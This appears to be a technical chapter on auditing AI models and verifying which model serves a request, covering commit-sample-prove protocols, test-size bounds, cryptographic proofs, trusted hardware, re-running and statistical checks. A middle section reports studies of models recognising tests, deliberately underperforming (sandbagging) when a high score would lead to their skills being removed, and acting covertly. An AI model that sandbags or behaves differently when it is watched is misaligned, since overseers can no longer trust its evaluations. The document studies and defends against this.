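A model can do well in an audit and badly elsewhere even if the builder proves that it was trained correctly. Luck and colleagues produced such models by forging the training data and leaving the training procedure unchanged. They used decision trees on six standard datasets about employment, income, credit and crime, with audit sets of 500 or 1,000 records. In one attack, a model with more than 99% accuracy on the audit set was right on less than 30% of fresh records from the same distribution. In a fairness audit, the forged models treated men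 and women almost identically on the audit records, but in use their output was yes for nearly everyone of one sex and no for nearly everyone of the other. Two common statistical tests for comparing datasets regularly found nothing unusual in the forged data.

These are small models on tabular data, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But the argument doesn't depend on model size, and larger models can memorise more.

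The remedy is a protocol that Luck and colleagues call commit-sample-prove, in which the auditor draws the records only after receiving the commitment. They prove that if the commitment and the proof system are secure, the protocol's soundness and completeness errors are essentially those of the statistical test. At least one existing accuracy system could fit into this protocol with little change.

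Committing to the weights before testing does not help with every property. One of the nine systems proves that a builder used a training method that protects the privacy of people in the training data. The builder can weaken that protection by entering the same person's record several times, without knowing any of the audit data. Fresh tests do not solve this problem because the claim is about the training data, which the builder chooses.

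### How many fresh tests a claim about the average needs

Let p be the committed model's true success rate on D, and let p̂ be its success rate on n fresh tests. The supplier claims that p is at least 95%, and the hospital accepts the model if p̂ is at least 95%. The hospital allows a margin of t = 0.02, so it wants protection only against accepting a model with p below 93%. Such a model passes only if p̂ exceeds p by more than t.

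Let Xᵢ be 1 if the model gets test i right and 0 if it does not. Because the builder fixed the model before the draw, the Xᵢ are independent and each has mean p. (The evaluator restarts the model before each record, so that no memory connects them.) For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

Pr[p̂ − p ≥ t] ≤ e^(−λnt) · (E[e^(λ(X₁ − p))])^n.

Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the expectation on the right is at most e^(λ²/8) for any score between 0 and 1. The bound is then smallest at λ = 4t, where it becomes

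Pr[p̂ − p ≥ t] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

To keep this below 1%, the hospital needs n ≥ ln(100)/(2 × 0.02²), or at least 5,757 tests. This number does not depend on the model's size, its architecture or the builder's intentions.

The number is larger than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality covers every kind of score between 0 and 1, including scores that vary much more than those of a model that is nearly always right. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers gives about 900 tests.

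This rule protects the hospital but can fail an honest supplier. A model whose true rate is exactly 95% scores below 95% about half the time, so its completeness error is about 50%, and more tests don't change that. With 5,757 tests, a supplier who wants a 99% chance of passing needs a model that is right about 95.7% of the time. Suppliers who understand this will claim a slightly lower rate than they believe their model has.

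The parties can instead put the pass mark at 94%, halfway between the two rates. Each error then requires a deviation of only one percentage point, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many tests, 23,026, to keep both error probabilities below 1%. The exact calculation gives about 3,500. Luck and colleagues use the same rule in their protocol. With 40,000 tests and the same one-point margins, both error probabilities stay below 0.1%. The number of tests matters more in their protocol because the work of producing a zero-knowledge proof typically grows with it.

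Allowing for repeated attempts takes surprisingly few extra tests. To keep the total chance of accepting any of 27 bad models below 1%, the hospital divides the 1% by 27. With the pass mark at 95%, each attempt then takes 9,877 tests instead of 5,757. The hospital needs to know the number of attempts to do this, which is another reason to record the failures.

#### The formal condition

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of systems in which AI agents hire and pay one another, turn this kind of guarantee into a definition. It uses the following quantities:

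| Symbol | Meaning | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| h | The model together with its code, tools and settings | The complete billing system |
| I | The period for which the attestation is valid | One year |
| μ_h | The true average score of h on the reference distribution during I | The true success rate |
| θ | The claimed level | 95% |
| η | The tolerance | 2 percentage points |
| β | The permitted soundness error for each evaluation | 1% |

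An attestation procedure is sound if, for every builder who keeps to the protocol,

Pr[the verifier accepts and μ_h < θ − η] ≤ β + negl(λ).

The last term is a negligible allowance for someone breaking the cryptography, where λ is the security parameter (roughly the key length). The builder has to commit to h, the claimed level, the distribution and the evaluation procedure before anyone samples the test data. h and the distribution have to stay the same throughout I. The service also has to link each request it answers to h, and it must be impossible to transfer the attestation to another system.

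A verifier who rejects everyone satisfies this condition, so it does not guarantee completeness. The probability that an accepted claim is false also differs from β, because it depends on who applies. Suppose only one supplier in 100 has a model that deserves to pass, and the other 99 have models just below 93% that each pass 1% of the time. About half of all accepted models would then be bad. Most bad models are probably much worse than 93% and would pass far less often, but a buyer in a market where many suppliers exaggerate has good reason to ask for a smaller β.

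The requirement that the distribution stay the same is also hard to meet. If a hospital opens a burns unit in March, its distribution D changes, and the attestation from January no longer covers its records, even though the supplier has changed nothing.

### Twenty hospitals at once

A supplier may claim 95% at each of twenty hospitals. An evaluator who tests each hospital separately and wants a total soundness error of 1% needs 9,502 tests per hospital, or 190,040 altogether.

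When the hospitals have nothing in common, the lower bound of Wu and colleagues shows that an evaluator needs at least on the order of m/ε² queries for m hospitals and accuracy ε. The proof uses a construction in which each hospital has a single type of record, and a separate coin toss makes the model right slightly more or slightly less than half the time on that type. Answers from one hospital then contain no information about another. If the evaluator makes n queries in total, some hospital receives at most n/m of them on average, and it takes on the order of 1/ε² queries to determine which way that hospital's coin fell. An evaluator who only wants the rate at the *worst* hospital needs as many queries, because any of them could be the worst.

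Real hospitals have many types of record in common. Suppose no type of record is more than twice as common at any of the twenty hospitals as it is in a national pool. The evaluator can then draw records from the pool and, for each hospital, multiply every score by the ratio of that record's frequency at the hospital to its frequency in the pool. The weighted scores lie between 0 and 2, and their expected value is the average score at that hospital. Hoeffding's inequality gives 38,005 tests for all twenty hospitals together, a fifth of the number needed to test each one separately. For 200 hospitals the number rises only to about 49,500. Wu and colleagues show that some growth with the logarithm of the number of hospitals is unavoidable, even if the evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers.

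The saving depends on knowing the ratios, so an evaluator would have to estimate how common each type of record is at each hospital. Errors in those estimates directly cause errors in the rates.

### What a hash of the weights leaves free

The same weights can give different results when run with different software or settings, even though their hash stays the same. Al-Dahle used this point to defend Meta, attributing Llama 4's uneven quality to the services that ran it, which he expected to need several days to set it up properly. Scoring can matter as much as setup. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, began to accept multiple-choice answers written as "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that Llama 4 Scout's score on the company's index then rose from 36 to 43, though the model had not changed.

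The builder can commit to the whole configuration, as Sun and colleagues require. To do this, the builder lists a hash or version number for every component and publishes a hash of the list. This works better for some components than for others.

| Component | A change that could alter the billing results | Can the builder commit to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | A new line tells it to choose the cheaper code when in doubt | Yes |
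| Reference documents | The official code list appears in a new edition | Yes, but only until the next edition |
| Memory | The model keeps notes on earlier patients | To its starting state and the rules for updating it |
| Outside tools | A web search returns different pages | No, unless the builder keeps a copy of the pages |
| Safeguards | A filter starts to block records that mention overdoses | Yes, though urgent repairs will break the commitment |
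| Numerical settings | The operator rounds 16-bit weights to 4 bits to save money | Yes |

Checking the hash of the weights file doesn't always detect rounding. If the operator stores the rounded weights, their hash no longer matches the committed one. But if the serving software rounds the original weights as it loads them, the file's hash still matches even though a different model is answering. Even with identical settings, rounding can differ slightly between types of chip. An evaluator can treat this variation as part of the model's randomness, as long as tests and real use run on the same mix of hardware.

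The need to retest after a change can conflict with the need to fix safeguards quickly. If someone discovers a prompt that makes the model reveal patients' names, the hospital wants the supplier to block it that afternoon, without waiting for 5,757 new tests. The parties could agree beforehand that certain filters may become stricter without notice. The claim about leaks would still hold, because a stricter filter can't make the model reveal more. But the filter can block legitimate records, so the claim about billing accuracy might no longer hold.

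A builder also cannot commit on behalf of its users. The claim that a model *cannot* break into a hospital's network has to hold when the model is combined with the tools an attacker would add, and no builder controls those tools.

### Models that recognise a test

A committed configuration can still behave differently under test if the model responds to signs that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term *evaluation awareness* to Needham and colleagues, who in 2025 asked leading models whether 1,000 transcripts and prompts from 61 datasets came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

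Recognising a test can change what a model does, though it doesn't always. The best-known evidence of such a change comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. They placed models in situations where they could act covertly, such as by withholding relevant information from the user, and then trained them to reason about a set of rules against deception. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

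However, the trained models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that inserting or removing such remarks changed how often the models acted covertly, and that they did so less often when they treated the situation as a test. Part of the measured improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

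A claim that a model lacks a capability can be wrong because the model deliberately underperformed. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research had models solve multiplication problems after reading some documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but only 34% when it read that a high score would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic skills. An evaluator who saw only the second score would greatly underestimate the model, and committing to its weights would not correct the mistake.

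The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether evaluators can catch this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training brought the hidden skills back, even with a single correct demonstration of the task, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. An evaluator who holds the weights can retrain a copy, and the committed hash shows that the copy started out as the model on sale.

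Later results are mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested refused more requests and received better safety scores. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted and removed such remarks in reasoning models with public weights and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test, acting on it and controlling that reaction are abilities that vary independently.

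Even the direction of the error is uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark written partly by UK government researchers, points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it sees that actions in a simulation have no consequences. An evaluator therefore can't correct the score by subtracting a standard amount. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to give any assessment of a new model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

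Counting those remarks gives only a rough measure, because a model can react to a test without mentioning it. To study this, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints to its Python code in tests but not in ordinary use. Type hints are harmless notes on what kind of data a program expects, and here they reveal that the model has recognised a test even when its reasoning does not mention one. The researchers also showed that adjusting the model's internal activations can make it behave during a test as it would with real users, but an evaluator needs access to the model's internals to do this.

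#### How closely a test has to resemble use

A model can react only to its inputs, which limits how far its behaviour in a test can differ from its behaviour in use. Let d be the *total variation distance* between the input distributions in the two settings, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score in testing differs from the average in use by at most d, a bound that Wu and colleagues use in one of their proofs. This holds for any fixed configuration, including one designed to detect tests. If the hospital's 5,757 tests support a rate of at least 93% and d is 0.03, the rate in use is at least 90%.

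"Inputs" must include everything that reaches the model, such as the account name, the time of day and the layout of the prompt. The hospital can make d very small by adding fresh records to the ordinary queue, through the same software and account, and having its coders check those records afterwards. The supplier's model then receives no cue that would let it treat the test records differently.

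Tests of dangerous capabilities cannot get this close. Nobody will let a model attack a working hospital's network as a test, so evaluators build a simulated one, which may have too few users, an empty mail server and implausibly convenient weaknesses. More realistic simulations help, but it is hard to say how much. If a classifier can tell equal numbers of test and real inputs apart with 60% accuracy, then d is at least 0.2. But if every classifier the evaluator tries does no better than chance, d may still be large, because the model may notice a difference that the classifiers missed.

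### What an update does to the attestation

Any change to a committed component, even to one weight out of a billion, produces a new hash. The attestation does not cover the new system, even if the change was an improvement. The old result may still be a reasonable guide to the new system, but the hospital would be relying on the supplier's account of what changed.

The strict response is to repeat the protocol after every update. A supplier that updates its model weekly would need 52 tests a year of 5,757 records each, or nearly 300,000 records. At a minute per record, they would take a senior coder about two and a half years. Because each test has its own 1% soundness error, the chance of accepting at least one bad version during the year could be as high as 41%.

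Reusing the old records is unsafe if the supplier has seen them, because it then knows the test. Luck and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend continuous sampling of fresh data. The evaluator can reuse one set of records, and so need fewer overall, if it can run the weights on its own machines, keep the records secret and tell the supplier only whether each version passed. The supplier then learns one bit per update. Over 52 updates it could react in at most 2^52 ways, so the bound for finite classes applies, and about 51,000 secret records keep the chance of accepting *any* bad version below 1%. Fresh tests with the same overall guarantee would take about 556,000 records. If the evaluator published exact scores, the supplier would learn more from each round and the secret test would become unreliable sooner. The records would also gradually become out of date.

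For small updates, the evaluator can compare the old version with the new one. If the two give different codes on only 0.5% of records drawn from D, the success rate cannot have fallen by more than 0.5 percentage points. This comparison needs no correct answers, so a computer can run it on a very large sample of unlabelled records, and the coders need to look only at the records where the versions disagree. The evaluator should always compare the new version with the one that the coders last tested in full. Otherwise, ten updates that each lose half a point could lower the rate by five points, even though each comparison showed only a small change.

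## Checking that the committed model is the one that answers

A hospital that uses the billing model over the internet receives only text, so it cannot hash the weights of the model that produced it. The supplier could switch to a cheaper model and leave the hash of the tested weights on its website. The hospital needs an *identity check*, a procedure that shows whether an answer came from the committed model.

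Some sellers appear to switch models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models, using statistical fingerprints to identify which model was answering. One reseller charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

The change can also be accidental. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider may unintentionally substitute a smaller model, one with more coarsely rounded weights, one from another family or a fine-tuned variant. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in Anthropic's service that for weeks kept the model from choosing its most likely words, so that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A hash of the weights would not reveal such a fault.

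### Cryptographic proofs of inference

The supplier can attach a cryptographic proof to each reply. The hospital sends a record as usual, gets back a billing code and a proof, and checks the proof with a small program. The proof establishes that the supplier knows weights W and a random string r such that

Com(W, r) = c and F(W, x) = y.

Here c is the commitment that the supplier published before the tests, and Com is the procedure that produced it. The complete input is x and the reply is y. F is the exact procedure for running the model, including every rounding step and the rule for choosing the next token. The commitment is binding, so the supplier cannot use weights other than W. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also keeps W secret.

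Checking can take much less work than running the model. Suppose the supplier claims that multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Recomputing C takes about 69 billion multiplications. The hospital can instead pick a random column of numbers v and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and C is wrong, the two results agree with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems extend this idea to the whole model, and use commitments so that the hospital doesn't need the tables.

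This arithmetic is exact, but models normally run on rounded floating-point numbers, so the supplier needs an integer version of the model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes the conversion, which fixes the range of the integers and the rescaling rules in advance and replaces non-linear functions with lookup tables. The integer version is a different configuration from the original, so the hospital has to run its fresh tests on it.

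#### What proofs cost

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model. That November, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a research prototype with a much lower overhead. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests.

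The prover needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The comparison is with prompt processing, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Models process text several times faster than they generate it, so the factor would probably be smaller for long replies.

Other recent systems prove different things on different hardware, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. The first two speeds below are derived from *Sable*'s (2026) figures per weight and token. The figure for Attestable, a commercial system, comes from *Cryptographic proofs over inference* on noze's company blog.

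| System | Model | Approximate speed on one GPU | Limits on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2.5 tokens per second | Older GPU; hides the weights; approximates non-linear functions |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 40 to 65 tokens per second | Does not hide the weights; fixes every rounding step |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second | No published code, so nobody outside can repeat the test |
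| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 tokens per second | Hides the weights; handles at most 1,024 tokens |

Estimates of how long zkLLM takes to prove a 2,000-token reply differ greatly. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days, at 803 seconds per token. The figures in *Sable* imply about 13 minutes for the whole reply, because a single pass covers all its tokens. The lower estimate applies when the supplier writes the reply first and proves it afterwards.

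Developers measured most of these speeds themselves. In one outside test, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran an existing prover on a model with 0.27 billion weights and got 57 tokens per minute, 0.89 times the reported rate.

If the hospital sent 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens a day and wanted a FlashProve proof for each, the supplier would need about 26 GPU-hours a day. The hospital would download 188 gigabytes of proofs and spend 47 hours checking them on one 24-thread processor. The hospital would do better to ask for proofs for only a random sample of requests, chosen after the replies have arrived.

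#### What a valid proof leaves out

FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that its proofs cover an integer version of the model that picks tokens by a deterministic rule. The supplier cannot run its usual software and attach a proof later. Ticong reports that the researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software, and none matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position. A looser rule would accept more of these replies but give a weaker guarantee.

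The hospital also has to trust the checking program. FlashProve includes a slow reference checker, which its developers formally proved sound, and a fast checker that has no such proof. The two agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formal version and the working code all match.

A valid proof covers only what enters and leaves the model. If the supplier adds hidden instructions to each record, x has to include them, and the hospital can't check the proof properly unless the supplier reveals them or commits to them. The proof doesn't cover a filter that alters the reply afterwards.

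### Checking a few steps instead of all of them

In *NanoZK* (2026), the supplier hashes the numbers that pass from each layer to the next and proves every layer separately. The user checks these proofs and compares the weight commitment with that of the announced model. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the supplier saves work by proving only a random sample of layers, so the user would miss a change confined to one layer unless the sample included that layer. The method was run on a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, though that result comes from a single run.

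Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, replace the proof with random spot checks:

1. The supplier commits to the weights with a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes whose top hash fixes every entry. It can later reveal one entry and show that it belongs to the tree without revealing the rest.
2. The hospital sends a record. The supplier runs the model and keeps the *trace*, the list of values that all the network's units produce.
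3. The supplier sends the reply together with a commitment to the trace.
4. The hospital sends a random number, which selects a path through the network. The path starts at an output unit, moves to a random unit that feeds into it, and continues back to the input.
5. For each unit on the path, the supplier reveals the unit's value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
6. The hospital checks the hashes and recomputes each unit's value.

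In step 6, a unit j passes if

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i),

where a_i are the incoming values, w_ij are the committed weights and φ is the unit's fixed non-linear function. In practice, the hospital has to allow for small rounding differences.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated random units. Their experiments showed that similar models compute almost the same things in their early layers, so a check there would often pass even if the supplier had used the wrong model. A full path includes the late layers and links the reply to the hospital's input.

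The spot check is much faster than zkLLM. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while producing a zkLLM proof on the same machine took 388 seconds. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. However, the spot check sends more data, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and each check reveals some of the weights. A client who made thousands of checks could collect a substantial part of the model, so the method suits models whose weights are already public.

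#### A substituted model or any false answer

The formal guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call *other-model soundness*, covers a supplier who runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. The supplier escapes detection with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst, where ε_sep is the probability that two models give clearly different outputs but similar traces, and ε_tst is the probability that the spot check misses a trace that differs clearly from the correct one.

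Both quantities have to be measured in experiments. Anchuri and colleagues compared the basic Llama 2 model with its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5% on average. On 25 short texts, the average mismatch grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and the test distinguished the models on every path. A version of the same model with slightly more rounding would probably be harder to detect, since its outputs and trace would be closer to the original's.

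*Full soundness* would also cover a supplier who invents a reply and then constructs a trace to support it. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge traces by gradient descent, and all 3.5 million paths they evaluated showed clear mismatches. They acknowledge that better attacks may exist, and full soundness for language models remains an open problem.

A forger may also be able to confine the inconsistency to a single unit in a layer of N units, which a random path would find with probability 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 units, a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,300 independent paths. At 3.4 megabytes each, these would total about 42 gigabytes for one reply, before any savings from overlap between paths.

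Spot checks are therefore a good defence against a supplier who runs a cheaper model all year. If the hospital fears that someone will falsify one particular patient's bill, it needs a full proof.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running. The hospital sends a fresh random number and gets back a signed report, which it checks before sending any records. The supplier's machine produces the report in these steps:

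1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it. The chip combines each new hash with the previous result, so nobody can later remove an entry or change the order. This is called *measured boot*.
3. The serving program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds that hash to the record.
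4. The chip signs the final record, the hospital's random number and a key for encrypting the connection.

The random number shows that the report is new, and the encryption key ties later replies to the machine that produced the report. The hospital then compares the report's weight hash with the one from the tests. The report can also cover the prompt, the filters and the program that rounds the weights, so it can reveal a change in numerical settings even when the weights file stays the same.

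This adds much less overhead than a cryptographic proof. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested H100 GPUs and found that protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, so it was close to zero for large models and long texts.

In return, the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the keys. Someone also has to read the measured software, because a hash shows only which program ran. A serving program could hash the right weights and then load others, and the chip's measurement of that program would still be genuine.

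Published attacks have broken some of the guarantees of trusted hardware, particularly where the attacker had physical access to the machine. noze notes that the H100's declared protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters more here than in the usual case, where a customer wants to keep data secret from other users of a cloud service, because a dishonest supplier may own the machine. Using an independent data centre would reduce the risk, because the supplier would need its cooperation to tamper with the hardware.

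Suppliers have their own reasons to install such hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data. If a supplier has already installed it, producing a signed report for the hospital adds little work.

### Recording answers and running them again

The hospital can also have an evaluator recompute a few of the supplier's answers. It sends its records as usual, and the supplier returns each answer with the settings and random seed that the model used. Both sides keep copies, and every evening the supplier publishes a hash of the day's inputs, outputs and seeds. The hospital draws a random sample only after checking the hash against its own copies, and the evaluator recomputes the sampled answers with the committed weights.

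Suppose the supplier used a substitute for a fraction f of the answers, and a re-run always exposes a substitute. As with random tests for a rare failure, the chance that k re-runs catch the supplier is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of answers substituted | 30 re-runs | 100 re-runs | 300 re-runs | Re-runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.8% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
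| 1% | 26.0% | 63.4% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 2,995 |

The sample size doesn't depend on how many answers the supplier gives. If the hospital sends a million requests a year, 300 re-runs cover 0.03% of them. Each re-run also takes less computing time than the original, because the evaluator can feed in the finished reply and process all its tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this is three to five times as fast as generating the reply.

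This method works less well on billing codes because a cheaper model will usually give the same code. If the two models disagree on only one record in ten, comparing codes in a re-run has a 10% chance of exposing a substituted answer. When the supplier substitutes 10% of answers, each re-run then has a 1% chance of catching it instead of 10%, so the hospital needs 299 re-runs instead of 29. Asking the model for a short explanation with each code would give the evaluator more text to compare.

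The evaluator has to hold the weights or supervise a machine that holds them. If the supplier allows neither, the hospital can't use the method. A small random sample also won't reliably catch a supplier who changes a few chosen answers.

#### Why the same weights can give different answers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. When rounding to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests they are processing. In mixture-of-experts models, the other requests can also affect which parts of the network handle a token.

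Most of these differences are tiny, but even a tiny one can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same model and software, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different replies.

Special software can remove the variation on a fixed type of chip, so the evaluator can demand an exact match. Otherwise, the evaluator must allow some difference. Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, which checks each token separately. The evaluator gives the model the original input and the supplier's reply up to that token, so an earlier difference doesn't affect later checks.

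The shared random seed does most of the work. Language models choose tokens at random, but many programs do this by adding random numbers to the tokens' scores and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the evaluator gets the same random numbers. Let t̂ be the token that the evaluator gets and t* the one that the supplier reported. The method measures

δ = (ℓ(t̂) + T·g(t̂)) − (ℓ(t*) + T·g(t*)),

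where ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number for it and T is the *temperature*, which controls how much the random numbers count. If the tokens agree, δ is zero. A rounding difference produces a small δ, while a different seed or model tends to produce larger ones. The evaluator averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted machines.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, the method distinguished runs with weights rounded to 4 bits from honest runs almost perfectly, in the best cases within 300 tokens. Coarser rounding of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues set the tolerance by pooling results from different chips, the basic version failed to detect that the largest model was running at a temperature of 1.1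 instead of 1.0.

The choice of trusted machines is partly a matter of judgement. For that same model, switching to a second popular program for running it changed the output about as much as the coarser working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left the second program out of their main pool because including it would have made the tolerance too wide to detect that kind of rounding. The hospital and supplier would avoid a dispute by naming the permitted software and chips in the commitment.

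The supplier can provide more evidence by sending a compressed copy of some of the model's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit rounding from as few as two tokens this way. The supplier has to run the committed model to produce the right values, so it saves nothing by cheating. But it could run that model over any text, including text the model had not written, and the values it sent would still match.

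A hospital that cannot re-run the model could pay two competing suppliers to do so. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol that finds the correct answer if at least one of them is honest. When the two disagree, the hospital searches for the first step at which their computations differ, halving the range each time, and then checks only that step. For a computation of a billion steps, the search would take about 30 rounds. Both suppliers need matching arithmetic so that a harmless rounding difference isn't mistaken for dishonesty.

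### Comparing answers statistically

The hospital can check the model without the supplier's cooperation if it has reference answers from the right model. It sends ordinary prompts, receives ordinary text and tests whether the text looks like that model's output. This is difficult because honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, hidden instructions and rules against repetition, usually without documenting them.

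Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, handle this by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. For each token, they take its *surprisal* s, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. They subtract the surprisal H that one would expect on average from that model at that point. A reply's score is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

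where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token and the sums run over the reply. If the claimed model wrote the reply, z behaves roughly like a standard normal variable, which exceeds 3 about once in 740 draws. The method first finds the temperature that brings the z scores of the whole batch closest to zero overall, which absorbs most honest differences in settings. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises the alarm if there are more than honest settings produced in trial runs.

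Suppose the limit is seven replies out of 200 scoring above 3, as in one of the experiments. If the supplier substitutes 10% of answers, about 20 replies come from the other model, and at least eight of the 200 must score above 3 for the test to detect the substitution. Mei and colleagues tested this with real answers from two models with about 30 billion weights and from several substitutes. The table gives the chance of detection when a seller of Qwen3.8-27B sometimes uses its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host, with replies of up to 400 tokens.

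| Share of answers substituted | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| 25% | 82% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Models from another family were easier to detect. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations tested. But when the same predecessor came from its developer's own platform, the chance of detection on long replies never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

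None of the 26 ordinary honest providers set off the alarm in more than 7% of audits. A provider that documented adding its own instructions set it off in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. This provider had not replaced the model, but a hospital that had agreed on a whole configuration would want to know about the added instructions.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights to calculate the probabilities, so this version suits models that anyone can download.

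Earlier tests needed more reference material. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each answer with locally generated answers, typically 100 per prompt. When Mei and colleagues set the test's threshold to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it never detected 10% substitution with 200 short replies. They used their own adaptation of the test, so the original may do better when it has to tolerate a narrower range of settings.

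Other researchers have measured how well such tests distinguish a new model from new settings. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test using 80 prompts detected a complete change of model 78% of the time. It flagged a small change of temperature only 8% of the time, but flagged a change in how long the same model reasoned 61% of the time. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models from 10 families and also estimates what share of requests goes to a substitute model.

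Statistical tests are the easiest of these checks for a supplier to evade. If the test prompts look unusual, the supplier can send them to the committed model and everything else to a cheaper one. The rank-based test therefore uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. The hospital could use its real records, but a reply of one billing code contains very little text to analyse. The hospital would again do better to ask for a short explanation every time, so that test requests look like ordinary ones.

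### The four checks side by side

| Check | What comes back with the reply | What the hospital has to trust | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | A proof of the whole computation, or a commitment to the trace and some revealed steps | The cryptography and the checking program; for spot checks, also that forged traces are hard to build | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time of prompt processing for FlashProve; milliseconds for spot checks | Hidden instructions and later filters; spot checks can miss an invented reply |
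| Trusted hardware | A signed report on the software and weights | The chip, its manufacturer and the measured software | A slowdown of a few per cent | Physical attacks; faults in the measured software |
| Recording and re-running | A seed and settings, with a published hash of the records | The evaluator who holds the weights, and the chosen tolerance | A few hundred re-runs for a 1% substitution rate | Rare or targeted substitutions; changes within the tolerance |
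| Statistical comparison | Nothing extra | The reference answers or weights, and the supplier's inability to recognise test prompts | A few hundred requests | Similar models; low substitution rates |

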